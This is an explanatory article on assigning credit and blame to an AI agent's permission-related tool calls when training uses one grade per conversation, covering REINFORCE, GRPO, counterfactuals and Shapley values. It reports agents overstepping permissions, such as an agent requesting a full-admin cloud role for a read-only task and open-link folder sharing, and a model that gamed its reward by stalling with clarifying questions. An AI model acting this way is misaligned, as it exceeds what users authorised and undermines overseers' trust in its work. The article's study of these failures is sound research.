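# Assigning credit and blame for an AI agent's permission decisions when only the whole conversation is graded

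## One grade, many actions, and the calls that decide permissions

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many actions deserve praise or blame for a single result. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves through trial, reward and penalty, and AI agents have made it harder. An AI agent is a language model that uses outside programs to do things such as search files, edit a database or send an email. Each request to such a program is a tool call. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the messages, the tool calls and what the tools returned. The run usually gets one overall grade at the end, which developers use to train the model, compare versions of it, or decide how much freedom it should have next time. For all of these uses, developers need some view of what the grade implies about the separate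 calls.

Agent runs are often long, which makes it difficult to assign credit to individual actions. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, puts agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns. The simplest training methods penalize one wrong tool call at turn 3 as much as each of the dozens of correct calls that follow it. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor and trains its own coding model, reports in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that the final reward is good evidence that something went wrong but a noisy signal of where. If the model tries once to use a tool that doesn't exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake barely changes the reward.

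Some of those calls decide what the agent can access and who else can access it. Mistakes in these calls are unusual because they often don't affect the result. The agent finishes the task but does something the user never authorised along the way. This is overreach even if it causes no harm, and a grade for the finished task may not reflect it.

### Where the overall grade comes from

One source of whole-conversation grades is the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes shows users the question "How is Claude doing this session?" and collects one rating for everything so far. Anthropic's *Data usage* rules out training on these ratings, but Cursor does train on how users react. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that turns user responses into rewards and can produce a new version of the model every five hours. They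 expect that as agents take on longer tasks, users will come back every few hours and judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit, which will make feedback rarer but clearer. It will probably be clearer only about the outcome, since a user who comes back for the finished work has watched fewer of the calls that produced it.

The grade can also come from a judge model, which is a second language model that reads all or part of the trajectory and scores it against written criteria. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that judge models are flexible and can handle open-ended tasks, but that they can give the same run different scores on different occasions and need calibration against human graders.

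The remaining source is an automatic check of the final state, meaning the files or databases as the run leaves them. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the check looks for the reservation in the database. *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents serve simulated customers, computes its reward as r = r_action × r_output. The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, the second is 1 if the agent gave the customer all the necessary information, and each is otherwise 0. A run that leaves the database correct but omits one necessary fact from the reply therefore scores 0, the same as a run that went wrong from the start. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) makes the general point that task success is a single bit and does not show where a run went wrong.

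Developers can grade more than the final state. In a made-up example from Anthropic, the grade for a refund agent covers whether the ticket is closed, whether the agent verified the customer's identity, whether the refund stayed within $100, and whether the tone was kind. But if the run passes only when every part passes, and only the overall result is recorded, a skipped identity check and a cold tone get the same failing grade.

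### Four kinds of permission call

A permission call is a tool call that asks for approval, uses a more powerful tool than the task needs, changes who has access, or allows or denies another action.

The plainest of these is asking for approval, as when an agent asks the user before it emails a client. The agent doesn't always choose to ask. On the platform described in Anthropic's *Permission policies*, developers decide for each tool whether its calls run automatically, wait for the user, or go to the server, which runs the call, denies it or pauses for approval. When a setting imposes the pause, the model chose the tool but did not choose to ask, so it would be odd to credit it with caution. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). With a rate that high, a yes still authorizes the action,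 but it is weak evidence that anyone thought about whether the action was a good idea.

The choice of an over-powerful tool is harder to spot. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that answers a question about a calendar using a tool that can reach the whole workspace, including emails and files, when a tool that only reads the calendar would do. The paper defines a choice as over-privileged if a less powerful tool would have been enough at that step and the agent had not yet ruled it out. The same call can be excessive at turn 2 and right at turn 9, if by then the narrower tools have failed for some reason other than a passing connection error. The tool's name alone is therefore not enough to judge a call. An over-privileged call also need not break an explicit rule, since the agent was free to use every tool in the paper's tests.

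Changing who has access includes sharing a file, adding a member to a group or assigning a role. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. An automatic check stopped it.

Finally, one agent may decide whether another agent can take an action. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this arrangement for Codex, its coding agent, which works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer. When Codex wants to do something outside the sandbox, such as contact a blocked network address, a separate reviewer agent reads a compact transcript and the exact request, then allows or denies it. After a denial, Codex must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. If there is no safer way and the task fails, the conversation gets a bad grade, even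 though the reviewer may have been right to deny the request.

### The quarterly report

A small office task brings most of this together. A user asks an agent to send the quarterly report to a client, who should also be able to open the data behind it. The agent makes five calls:

1. It searches the files.
2. It shares the data folder with "anyone with the link", although sharing with the client alone would do.
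3. It reads the contact list.
4. It asks the user for approval to send, and gets it.
5. It attaches last year's report.

The client complains, and the user grades the conversation as bad.

The user noticed the fault in call 5, which is an ordinary mix-up and not a permission call. Call 2 is the overreach, and it is serious. According to Google's developer guide, permissions on a Google Drive folder pass down to every file and subfolder inside it, so the link opens everything in the folder, including anything added later. Google also allows expiry dates only on access for named users and groups, so an open link stays until somebody removes it. Call 4, the request for approval, is what a careful assistant should do. If the bad grade counts against the whole run, it counts against call 4 as much as call 5, and the agent becomes a little less likely to ask next time.

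In another run, the agent attaches the right report and everything else stays the same, including the open link. The client is content, and the user grades the conversation as good. This time the grade counts in favour of every action in the run, so the agent becomes a little more likely to share folders publicly.

The twin run is realistic. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient get care, and checked each action against the permissions the agent held at that moment. Grading the outcome alone would have passed all 921 runs that reached every required outcome, but 254 of them broke a procedural rule on the way, and in 164 of those the agent lacked a permission it needed.

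### Value and advantage

Reinforcement learning has standard terms for describing how much credit a call deserves. The state is the conversation so far plus the condition of the files and programs around the agent. The agent sees only part of the state. An action is what the agent does next, such as making a tool call. The policy is the set of probabilities the model gives to each possible action in a given state, and training changes those probabilities. (Product manuals often use "policy" for rules about what an agent may do, so those are called "permission rules" here.) The reward is the number that training is meant to raise. Here it is the overall grade, say 1 for good and 0 for bad, which arrives only at the end of the conversation.

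The value of a state, V(s), is the average reward the agent can expect from there if it carries on with its present policy. Q(s, a) is the same average on the condition that it first takes action a. As Zhang sets out, the advantage is the difference between them:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

An action has a positive advantage if it does better than the agent would do on average in that state. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

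Suppose the office agent attaches the right report in four runs out of five, and the user's grade depends only on the attachment. Just before call 5, the value is 0.8. Attaching last year's report guarantees a grade of 0, so its advantage is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. Attaching the right one has an advantage of 1 − 0.8 = +0.2. Calls 2 and 4 don't change the odds of a good grade, so whatever the agent does there, Q and V are both 0.8 and the advantage is zero.

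Nobody can work out these figures from a single run, and many training methods don't try to. GRPO, for instance, compares the grades of several runs of one task and gives every call in a run the same figure, which is that run's grade minus the average grade. If the average is 0.8, the request for approval in the bad run gets −0.8 and the open link in the twin gets +0.2, though both should get zero.

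Outcome supervision means training a model on a grade for the final result only, and process supervision means training it on grades for the individual steps.

Step grades look like the obvious cure, but a great deal depends on what the graders count as a good step. In *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test of judge models for agents that operate a computer, human annotators labelled 182 good and 164 bad actions. They looked for bad actions inside successful runs and good ones inside failed runs, as the example would suggest they should. Their criterion, though, was whether the action raised the probability that the run would succeed. That is close to asking for the sign of the advantage. By this test the open link is not a bad step unless the definition of success already excludes it. (It might: the annotators also failed runs that left behind harmful changes which somebody would have to put right.)

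### Chance, faulty attribution and the incomplete grade

Blame can fall on the wrong call for three different reasons, which are easy to confuse because a single run looks the same in each case.

Chance is the most familiar. Say the agent does the task ten times, sharing the folder openly in five runs and with the client alone in the other five. The sharing has no effect on the grade, and the agent attaches the wrong file in one of every five runs on average. The open-link runs will still have fewer bad grades than the others in roughly a third of such batches, and more in another third. These differences are due to chance and fade with more runs. Likewise, over many runs the open link receives +0.2 four times for every −0.8, which averages to zero.

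Collecting more data does not correct a faulty attribution method. Suppose a judge model has to name the step that ruined a run, and it tends to pick whatever came just before the visible failure. If that step was a request for approval, the judge will tend to blame the request however many runs it sees, and the repetition will make the wrong answer look better established. A better method would help, as would checking the existing one against runs where somebody changed the suspected call and observed the difference.

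The incomplete grade is a different problem, because it remains even when attribution is flawless. If the grade depends only on the attachment, the true advantage of the open link is zero. Even a perfect method with unlimited runs would estimate it as zero, so the agent would never learn to stop using open links.

It could easily be worse than that. Suppose one client in ten signs in with a different account, can't open a folder that the agent has shared with their address alone, and complains. Narrow sharing now leads to a good grade with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, against 0.8 for the open link. If the agent uses each half of the time, the value is 0.76, and the open link has an advantage of +0.04. That estimate is correct, but training on it teaches the agent to overreach, and more accurate attribution makes this more reliable.

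How much a grade leaves out depends on its source. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) criticises agent tests for often counting a run as a success when the agent completes the request, even if it made extra changes. A strict comparison of final states, like the one in *τ-bench*, can catch some of these changes, and it would catch the open link if it compared sharing settings. It can't catch the email reading in the calendar question, because reading doesn't change the final state. It also can't catch an agent that makes the right change without the approval it needed.

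An incomplete grade can distort asking as well as sharing. Part of the reward for Cursor's model came from the edits it made, and Jackson and colleagues found that the model had learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Attribution had worked correctly, since the questions did protect the reward. The team noticed the problem because the model was editing less and less, and they changed the reward function.

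## What happens when every action gets the same grade

The simplest way to train on an overall grade is to apply it to every action the agent took. This uniform credit follows from an exact formula for improving a policy, and it can work well with enough runs. When runs are long, though, it can take a very large number of them, and some of the blame assigned to a type of call never cancels out.

### The REINFORCE formula

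A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers inside it that training adjusts, written together as θ. Training aims to raise J(θ), the average grade over all the trajectories the agent might produce. If R(τ) is the grade of a trajectory τ and P_θ(τ) is its probability, then

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

The gradient ∇J is the direction of change in the parameters that raises J fastest. Only the probabilities depend on θ, so we only need their gradients, which the chain rule lets us write as ∇P = P ∇log P. Substituting this into the sum turns it back into an average over runs, which developers can estimate by having the agent do the task several times.

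The probability of a trajectory is a long product. It contains the probability of each action by the agent and of each response from the tools and the user. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the terms for the tools and the user drop out because they don't depend on the model's parameters. That leaves

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

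Here T is the number of actions and π_θ is the policy. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. Each term in the sum is the change in the parameters that makes action a_t more likely in state s_t, and every term is multiplied by the same grade R(τ). The request for approval therefore gets the same grade as the wrong attachment, without anyone having to decide that they deserve equal blame.

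A language model's smallest action is a token, which is a word or part of a word. A tool call consists of many tokens, and its probability is the product of their probabilities, so the formula works equally well with tokens in place of calls.

### The baseline and the group comparison

With grades of 0 and 1, plain REINFORCE is lopsided. A good run makes all its actions more likely, and a bad run changes nothing. Developers therefore subtract a baseline b from the grade, so that bad runs count against their actions. As long as b doesn't depend on the action, this leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible actions in a state add up to 1:

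$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

A good baseline does reduce the noise. The older method PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second model, called a critic, to predict the value of each state, and uses the predictions to give different tokens different credit. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, dropped the critic. A critic is typically about as large as the model it helps to train, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token gets a score. GRPO instead samples a group of G answers to the same question, 64 in the paper's own training, and compares their grades:

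$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token of answer i gets the advantage Â_i. The group average includes the answer's own grade, which slightly violates the condition on b. Without the division by the standard deviation, this only shrinks the average update by a factor of (G − 1)/G and doesn't change its direction. The division has a more noticeable effect. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that it gives groups more or less weight depending on how much their grades vary. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out. In both versions, if all the grades in a group are identical, every token in the group gets zero advantage.

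### Eight runs of the report task

Suppose the office agent sends the quarterly report eight times. It asks for approval in four runs and doesn't in the other four. Half of all runs fail because of a wrong attachment, which has nothing to do with asking. In one batch, the results are as follows, with the average grade of 0.5 as the baseline:

| | Good runs | Bad runs | Summed credit |
|---|---|---|---|
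| Asked for approval | 1 | 3 | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 |
| Did not ask | 3 | 1 | 1.5 − 0.5 = +1 |

Training on this batch makes the agent less likely to ask, though asking did no harm. Each of the eight runs is equally likely to be good or bad, so there are 2⁸ = 256 equally likely outcomes. The asking runs do worse than the others, as they did here, in 93 of them (36%), better in another 93, and equally well in 70.

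The two kinds of error are equally common, so they cancel on average. This makes the error noise rather than bias, and its average shrinks as runs accumulate. The average credit per asking call is typically about 0.18 away from zero with eight runs and about 0.018 with 800. The larger batch penalises asking more often, almost half the time, because exact ties become rare, but the penalties are tiny.

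Larger batches also help if asking makes a real difference. If asking raised the chance of a good grade from 50% to 60%, it would still be penalised about 26% of the time in batches of eight runs, but only about 0.2% of the time in batches of 800.

However, training updates the model after each batch, not once every 800 runs, so the agent's habits can drift by chance and may take a while to drift back. If the agent drifts down to asking in one run out of twenty, about two thirds of its groups of eight runs will contain no asking call that could earn credit.

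### Why long runs need more repetitions

In the example, all the noise in the credit for asking came from another call. Longer runs are noisier because the same figure multiplies the update for every action. A run of 50 calls produces about ten times as many misplaced updates as a run of five, but still only one useful update, from the call that mattered. Zhang therefore puts the total variance of the update at roughly the number of turns times the variance of the grade.

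Wei and colleagues prove an upper limit that grows in the same way, assuming grades between 0 and 1 and a cap on how much any single action can contribute. They also measured the noise in two simulated control tasks, as the variance of the update divided by the squared size of its average. When they lengthened the runs from 5 actions to 200, this ratio rose from 13 to 533 for a swinging pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 for a running robot. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that the variance of the returns after a given action can grow exponentially with the length of the run. The variance of a single grade between 0 and 1 can't grow this way, because it is never more than a quarter.

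More runs per update reduce the noise. Wei and colleagues trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to complete command-line tasks, in runs that averaged 26 to 30 turns and got one grade at the end. With 128 or 512 runs per update, PPO beat GRPO by up to 5.9 percentage points. With 2,048, the two methods finished within 0.6 points of each other, and GRPO used 18–29% less compute. The researchers trained only one model for each setting, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain. Still, extra runs would not have closed the gap if uniform credit had mostly been pushing the model in a wrong direction. On single-turn math problems, GRPO needed fewer runs per update to catch up with the same two versions of PPO, 1,024 for one and 256 for the other.

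If an agent has a reason to widen somebody's access in 1% of its runs, only about 20 runs in a batch of 2,048 provide any evidence about that permission decision.

### The echo trap

Noisy credit is one suggested reason that agents can become repetitive during training. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on simple games, including a box-pushing puzzle and a choice between two gambles. Early in training, the models reasoned in varied ways. Later they repeated the same phrases whatever the situation, and their performance collapsed. The researchers named this the "echo trap". In one game, the grades stopped varying around step 40, a warning sign that came before the average grade collapsed around step 90.

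Zhang attributes the trap to uniform credit, arguing that the signal is too noisy to separate productive actions from redundant ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because the collapse also happened in the gambling game, which has only one turn and so no other turns to receive the same credit. It happened under PPO too, although the critic delayed it in two of the games. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest that training strengthened shortcuts the models already had.

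*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, examines the other terms in the training update. When all runs of a task get nearly the same grade, subtracting the average leaves almost nothing. The update also includes terms that keep the model close to its original version and keep its output varied, and these are equally strong on every task. When the grades provide little signal, these terms dominate the update, and the model's reasoning stops depending on the task. Both papers address this by training mainly on tasks where the grades vary most.

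That remedy probably makes training more stable, but it does nothing about overreach in tasks that the agent completes reliably. If all eight runs share the data folder openly and all eight clients are satisfied, the group has no variation and the filter discards it, so the agent keeps sharing folders openly.

### Blame that more runs do not remove

The eight-run example assumed that asking was unrelated to how the run was going. Suppose instead that the agent tends to ask when the run is already going badly. In half of its runs, the contact list is out of date. The agent asks in 80% of these runs, and 20% of them succeed. In the other half, it asks in 20% of runs, and 80% succeed. Within each half, the success rate is the same whether the agent asks or not.

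The average grade is still 0.5. In 100 runs, the agent asks 40 times when it is in trouble, with an average credit of −0.3, and 10 times when things are going smoothly, with an average credit of +0.3. The total credit for asking is −12 + 3 = −9. It becomes more negative with more runs, reaching about −900 after 10,000, even though asking never affected any grade.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies this effect for tool calls in general. It analyses a common multi-turn version of GRPO, which counts each run's grade once per turn when it computes the average and the standard deviation. The paper proves that, for a group with both correct and incorrect runs, the total credit on tool-call tokens is

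$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\left(\bar{m}^{+} - \bar{m}^{-}\right)$$

M is the number of turns in the group, N is the number of tokens the model wrote, and σ is the standard deviation of the grades. The two terms in the bracket are the average number of tool-call tokens per turn in correct runs and in incorrect runs. Everything outside the bracket is positive, so the total is negative exactly when incorrect runs average more tool-call tokens per turn.

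A group of four runs is enough to see this. Assume that each turn is either one tool call or the final answer, and that all turns are equally long:

| | Turns per run | Calls per run | Credit per call | Total for calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct runs | 2 | 1 | +1.41 | +2.83 |
| Two incorrect runs | 4 | 3 | −0.71 | −4.24 |

Although half the runs succeeded, the scores for the calls add up to −1.41, while those for the final answers add up to +1.41. Every call in an incorrect run gets the same negative score, including calls that worked perfectly before the model made a reasoning mistake.

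### Length and retries

The total also depends on how much each run counts. Many training programs average over all tokens in the batch, so a run with ten times as many tokens has ten times the influence. In the four-run example, this gives the calls −0.12 per token, whereas weighting each run equally would give them +0.09.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* compared the two weightings on 500 batches from training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a tool that runs Python code. Weighting by length turned the tool calls' total from positive to negative in 368 batches (73.6%) and from negative to positive in five. The share of batches with a negative total rose from 8.2% to 80.8%.

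Length weighting may not be the mistake here. REINFORCE adds up one term for every token, so a long run is supposed to contribute more terms. Equal weighting departs from the formula by making each action in a long run count for less. But *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) also treats the extra influence of long runs as something to control. The 73.6% comes from recomputing the credit on the same batches, so it doesn't show how a model trained with equal weights would have turned out.

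Retries help explain why incorrect runs contain so many calls. When the model's first call failed, it made another call on the next turn 89.4% of the time, compared with 11.9% after a success. It wrote a median of 2,048 tokens after a failed first call and 107 after a successful one. If the run ends badly, each attempt to recover gets the same blame as the original error, even if the attempt worked. If an agent responded to a failed call by asking the user what to do, that question would also get the same blame in a run that ended badly.

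### Does a negative total change behaviour?

A negative total for a type of call doesn't necessarily teach the agent to avoid it. In the contact-list example, the troubled runs in which the agent didn't ask also had an average credit of −0.3, so training pushes against both options. The 40 pushes against asking are weak because asking was the likely choice. The 10 pushes against not asking are four times as strong, so the two sets cancel exactly. If training followed the REINFORCE formula with unlimited runs, the −9 would do no harm.

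In real training, a small batch may contain none of the rare, strong pushes needed for balance. Wei and colleagues also list several ways language-model training departs from their analysis of the formula, such as learning from runs produced by a slightly outdated version of the model.

In the tool-call experiment, accuracy on test problems peaked at 38.95% at step 200 and fell to 26.64% by step 500, below the 35% of a model trained without tools. The share of runs with a tool call rose slightly, from 68% in the first 200 steps to 72% in the rest, but the share of calls that ran successfully fell from 69% to 48%. As the paper suggests, the negative credit may have damaged the way the model wrote its calls, but it didn't make calls rarer. This was also a single training run in which several things changed together, so it can't settle what caused the decline.

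### Three corrections and their results

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* proposes three changes to training, which it combines under the name Transition-Aware Credit Assignment.

*Advantage Projection* removes the negative total. For each task, it computes the average credit on tool-call tokens. If the average is negative, it adds the same amount to each of these tokens' credit, which raises the average to zero and keeps the differences between tokens the same. In the four-run example the amount is 0.18, so calls in correct runs go from 1.41 to 1.59 and calls in incorrect runs go from −0.71 to −0.53.

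*Decision Contrast* focuses on whether the agent uses a tool at all. It compares the average grade of runs that used a tool with that of runs that answered directly, and adjusts the credit on the tokens that begin a tool call or an answer. The adjustment is smaller when either group has only a few runs.

*Supervised Replay* is closer to imitation than to credit assignment. It stores tool calls from correct runs and trains the model to reproduce them in the situations where they occurred.

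Together, the corrections improved every average that the paper compares with multi-turn GRPO:

| Model and task | Multi-turn GRPO | With the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics (six tests) | 28.63% | 33.24% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 39.90% | 43.51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 42.59% | 45.97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 13.61% | 15.17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, programming (test score) | 41.98 | 53.70 |
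| Qwen2.5-1.5B, simulated shopping | 56.8% | 67.2% |

Removing any one correction from the smaller Qwen model lowered its mathematics score by between 2.66 and 3.03 percentage points. Removing Advantage Projection lowered it by 2.97 points, which is the paper's best evidence that negative tool credit does harm. But Advantage Projection also favours tool calls in general, and good tool calls help on these tasks. The models are small, and the paper doesn't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

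One comparison in the paper involves an instruction similar to a permission rule. The instructions required the model to run code at least once before answering, but the grade depended only on the answer. Over the first 100 steps, the smaller Qwen model ran code in 1.5% of its runs under ReTool, another training method, and in 76% with the corrections. The two versions were about equally accurate in training, so the grade gave almost no sign that one of them usually failed to follow the instruction.

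Faulty credit does not explain all of this. Before training, the model scored 5.5% when prompted to use the tool and 21% without it, so skipping the code probably did improve its grades at first. If so, the credit was correct, but the grade did not account for whether the model followed the instruction to use the tool.

### Adding up credit for permission calls

The proof in *When Credit Turns Against Tools* holds for any set of tokens the model writes, so a developer could use training logs to add up the credit separately for approval requests, over-powerful tools, access changes, and decisions to allow or deny. The paper's experiments did not single out permission decisions. Its agents ran code, tested programs and shopped on a simulated website.

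The totals would show which permission decisions tend to occur in badly graded runs. Denials would probably be among them if the grade also trains the reviewer agent, since a blocked request can leave the task unfinished. Approval requests could have a negative total if agents mostly ask about unclear tasks. Open links might well have a positive total, since a link that works for everybody produces few complaints.

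A negative total would only be a reason to look more closely at those calls. In the contact-list example, asking appears to lower the credit until the developer looks at the troubled runs separately, where the average is −0.3 with or without a request. Logs don't usually label the troubled runs, so finer methods compare different actions from the same point in a run.

The corrections would also need care. Advantage Projection reduces the blame on whatever type of call the developer applies it to. That might help with approval requests, but applying it to access changes would also reduce the blame on open links. Decision Contrast is as affected by chance as the grades it compares. In the eight-run example, it would rate asking 0.5 worse than not asking, before any reduction for the small groups. Supervised Replay saves calls from well-graded runs as examples to imitate, so it would include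 the open link from the run with the right attachment and the satisfied client.

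## What it means for one action to be responsible

To find out what a single call did to the grade, a developer has to compare it with something else the agent could have done at the same point. The expected difference is the call's counterfactual contribution:

$$\Delta(a,a') = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a, \rho] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a', \rho]$$

Here s is the state just before the call, a is the call the agent made, and a′ is the alternative. The letter ρ covers everything that follows: how the agent and the user continue, when the run stops, and how the grader scores it. Zhang gives a more general version in which a′ is drawn at random from a stated range of actions. If a′ is drawn from the agent's own policy and the agent then continues as usual, the contribution equals the advantage.

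Zhang warns against calling every such number "credit", because a different alternative, continuation or grader gives a different quantity. This difference matters for the request for approval.

### Three values for one request

Suppose the user refuses one request in ten. After a refusal, the agent stops, so the client gets nothing and the grade is bad. If the user approves, the agent attaches the right report four times out of five. Asking therefore leads to a good grade with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Suppose also that if the agent asks at the start of the run, the user usually names the right file, which raises the chance of a good grade to 0.9.

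| Alternative to asking just before sending | Chance of a good grade with the alternative | Contribution of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Send without asking | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| Don't send | 0 | +0.72 |
| Ask at the start of the run | 0.90 | −0.18 |

All three values are correct. Comparing with asking earlier takes more work because the developer has to go back to the start and let the agent repeat the search and the sharing too.

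The −0.08 also depends on the agent giving up after a refusal. If the agent instead fixes what the user objected to and the user approves the second request, asking leads to a good grade with probability 0.8, and its contribution is 0. Changing the grader can have a larger effect: if every unapproved email gets a bad grade, sending without asking never leads to a good grade, and the contribution of asking rises from −0.08 to +0.72.

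Deleting an action also measures something different from replacing it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, study teams of language-model agents that pass messages to each other. If a developer deletes one agent's message, the later agents get an empty message that they might never see in practice. The result measures the value of having that agent there, not the value of its particular message, and more runs don't fix this. The error is the same for every message the agent could have written at that point, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but it distorts comparisons with other points in the run.

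### This run, or runs like it

Whether a particular run would have gone better if the agent hadn't asked is a different question from whether such runs go better on average. In the simpler case, the grade depends only on the attachment and asking makes no difference. A developer takes a run that ended with the wrong file, returns to the request, and lets the agent send without asking. The new run has an 80% chance of attaching the right file, and if it does, asking appears to have lowered the grade by a full point. If the developer starts from a good run instead, the new run has a 20% chance of attaching the wrong file, and asking then appears to have raised the grade by a point. The two errors cancel over many runs, but a single comparison can easily mislead.

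Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, reduce this problem by reusing the random numbers with which the model picked its later words. If changing the action makes no difference to what follows, the new run ends like the old one and the difference between their grades is exactly zero. With question-answering agents, this cut the share of credit with the wrong sign from 21.7% to 6.9%. The method works because their search tool, documents and grader always respond to the same input in the same way. It can't control for variation in how a person answers an approval request, because a person has no random numbers to reuse.

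### When the contribution can be known

Zhang proves that developers can estimate an action's contribution without bias if they restore the state before the action, run the action and an alternative from there, and use the same continuation rules and grader for both. Both actions must also be possible in that state. The result is nearly true by definition, but its conditions are demanding.

Pasting the old conversation back into the model restores the text, but not the files and programs around the agent, and not necessarily the model's exact internal state partway through its writing. To rerun the request for approval, a developer would need an unsent email, a folder still open to anyone with the link, and a user who hasn't yet seen the question. Zhang also recommends rerunning the *same* action several times to see how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

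Chen and colleagues sort systems into three cases:

- **Recorded.** The trajectory contains everything that affects the rest of the run, and the developer puts all of it back.
- **Resampled.** Some part is random, and the developer draws it afresh with the right probabilities, for example with a simulated user who refuses one request in ten. The estimate is noisier but still unbiased.
- **Hidden state.** Something that matters is in neither group, and there is no guarantee.

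They treat a system as having hidden state unless someone can show otherwise. Most office agents with real users would probably count as having hidden state.

Text logs alone can leave it unknown whether an action's contribution to the grade was positive or negative. Zhang proves this with a small abstract example, which can be restated in terms of reports. Suppose half of 100 reports carry a "confidential" label that the agent sees on the screen but the log omits. The agent asks for approval whenever it sees the label and never otherwise. All 100 runs get good grades.

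An agent may have two kinds of user. Some would complain if it sent a confidential report without their approval, but don't mind questions. Others don't care whether it gets approval for confidential reports, but would be annoyed if it asked about an ordinary one.

| Good grades | Users who dislike surprises | Users who dislike interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 labelled reports, agent asked | 50 | 50 |
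| 50 unlabelled reports, agent didn't ask | 50 | 50 |
| The labelled reports, had it not asked | 0 | 50 |
| The unlabelled reports, had it asked | 50 | 0 |
| All 100, always asking | 100 | 50 |
| All 100, never asking | 50 | 100 |
| **Contribution of asking** | **+0.5** | **−0.5** |

Only the top two rows show what happened, and they are the same for both kinds of user. A simple comparison of the logged runs gives a contribution of zero, which is wrong in both cases, and more runs of this kind wouldn't help. No method that uses only the text, the actions and the grades can do better.

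Logs can still be enough if two conditions hold among runs in matching states. Whether the agent asked must be unrelated to how the run would have gone with or without asking (exchangeability), and the agent must sometimes ask and sometimes not (positivity). In the earlier example with the outdated contact list, recording which runs were in trouble would be enough, because the agent sometimes asked and sometimes didn't in both kinds of run. Here, recording the label would meet the first condition but not the second, since the agent never sends a labelled report without asking. Somebody would have to make it do so, preferably with simulated reports and users, because sending a real labelled report without asking would be overreach.

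### Four grades of evidence

Zhang uses these results to sort evidence about credit into four grades. The strongest evidence comes from restoring the state and running both actions. The second strongest comes from comparing logged runs, provided that whoever makes the comparison states the two conditions and gives reasons to believe they hold.

The third grade of evidence is a counterfactual simulated by a model. A language model might read the finished run and write out how the user would have reacted if the agent hadn't asked for permission. The result reflects the model's idea of the user, which may be nothing like the real user. The weakest grade covers predictions and proxies, such as a judge model's assessment that a request looked helpful or a critic's forecast of the final score.

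Weak evidence can be good enough for training, and checking a proxy against restored runs can justify more trust in it. But a judge model's low score for a request does not show that the request caused the bad grade. Only 10 of the 42 methods that Zhang examined in full explicitly address the possibility that the agent or the log is missing something relevant to the outcome.

### When two calls share the blame

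Even if the developer knew exactly what would have happened in every case, people could still disagree about how to divide the blame.

The simplest method is leave-one-out, which removes one call, keeps the rest, and measures how much the result changes. Research on teams of agents uses a similar method called difference rewards, which compares the team's reward with what it would have been if one agent had taken a default action.

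Suppose an agent opens a data folder to anyone with the link, then posts the link on a public web page, and strangers read the data. The leak required both calls. If the folder had stayed closed, the link would have been useless, and if the agent hadn't posted the link, nobody would have found it. Leave-one-out assigns each call a blame of 1, so the total is 2 for a single leak.

In another run, the agent posts the data itself on a public page and also emails it to a public mailing list. Either call alone would have leaked the data. Removing just one would not have prevented the leak, so leave-one-out assigns zero blame to each call, even though the two calls caused the leak.

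The Shapley value, an idea from cooperative game theory, avoids both totals. It adds the calls one at a time in every possible order and gives each call the average of what it adds:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

N is the set of all n calls, S is a group of calls that doesn't include call i, and v(S) is the size of the leak if only the calls in S had taken place. Suppose there are two calls and the leak has size 1. The call that comes second adds 1 if the leak requires both calls, and the call that comes first adds 1 if either is enough. In both cases, each call adds 1 in one of the two possible orders and 0 in the other, so each gets the average, ½.

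Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, restate the classic argument for this division, which is that it is the only one that distributes exactly the total blame, gives equal contributors equal blame, and never lowers a contributor's blame when its marginal contributions grow.

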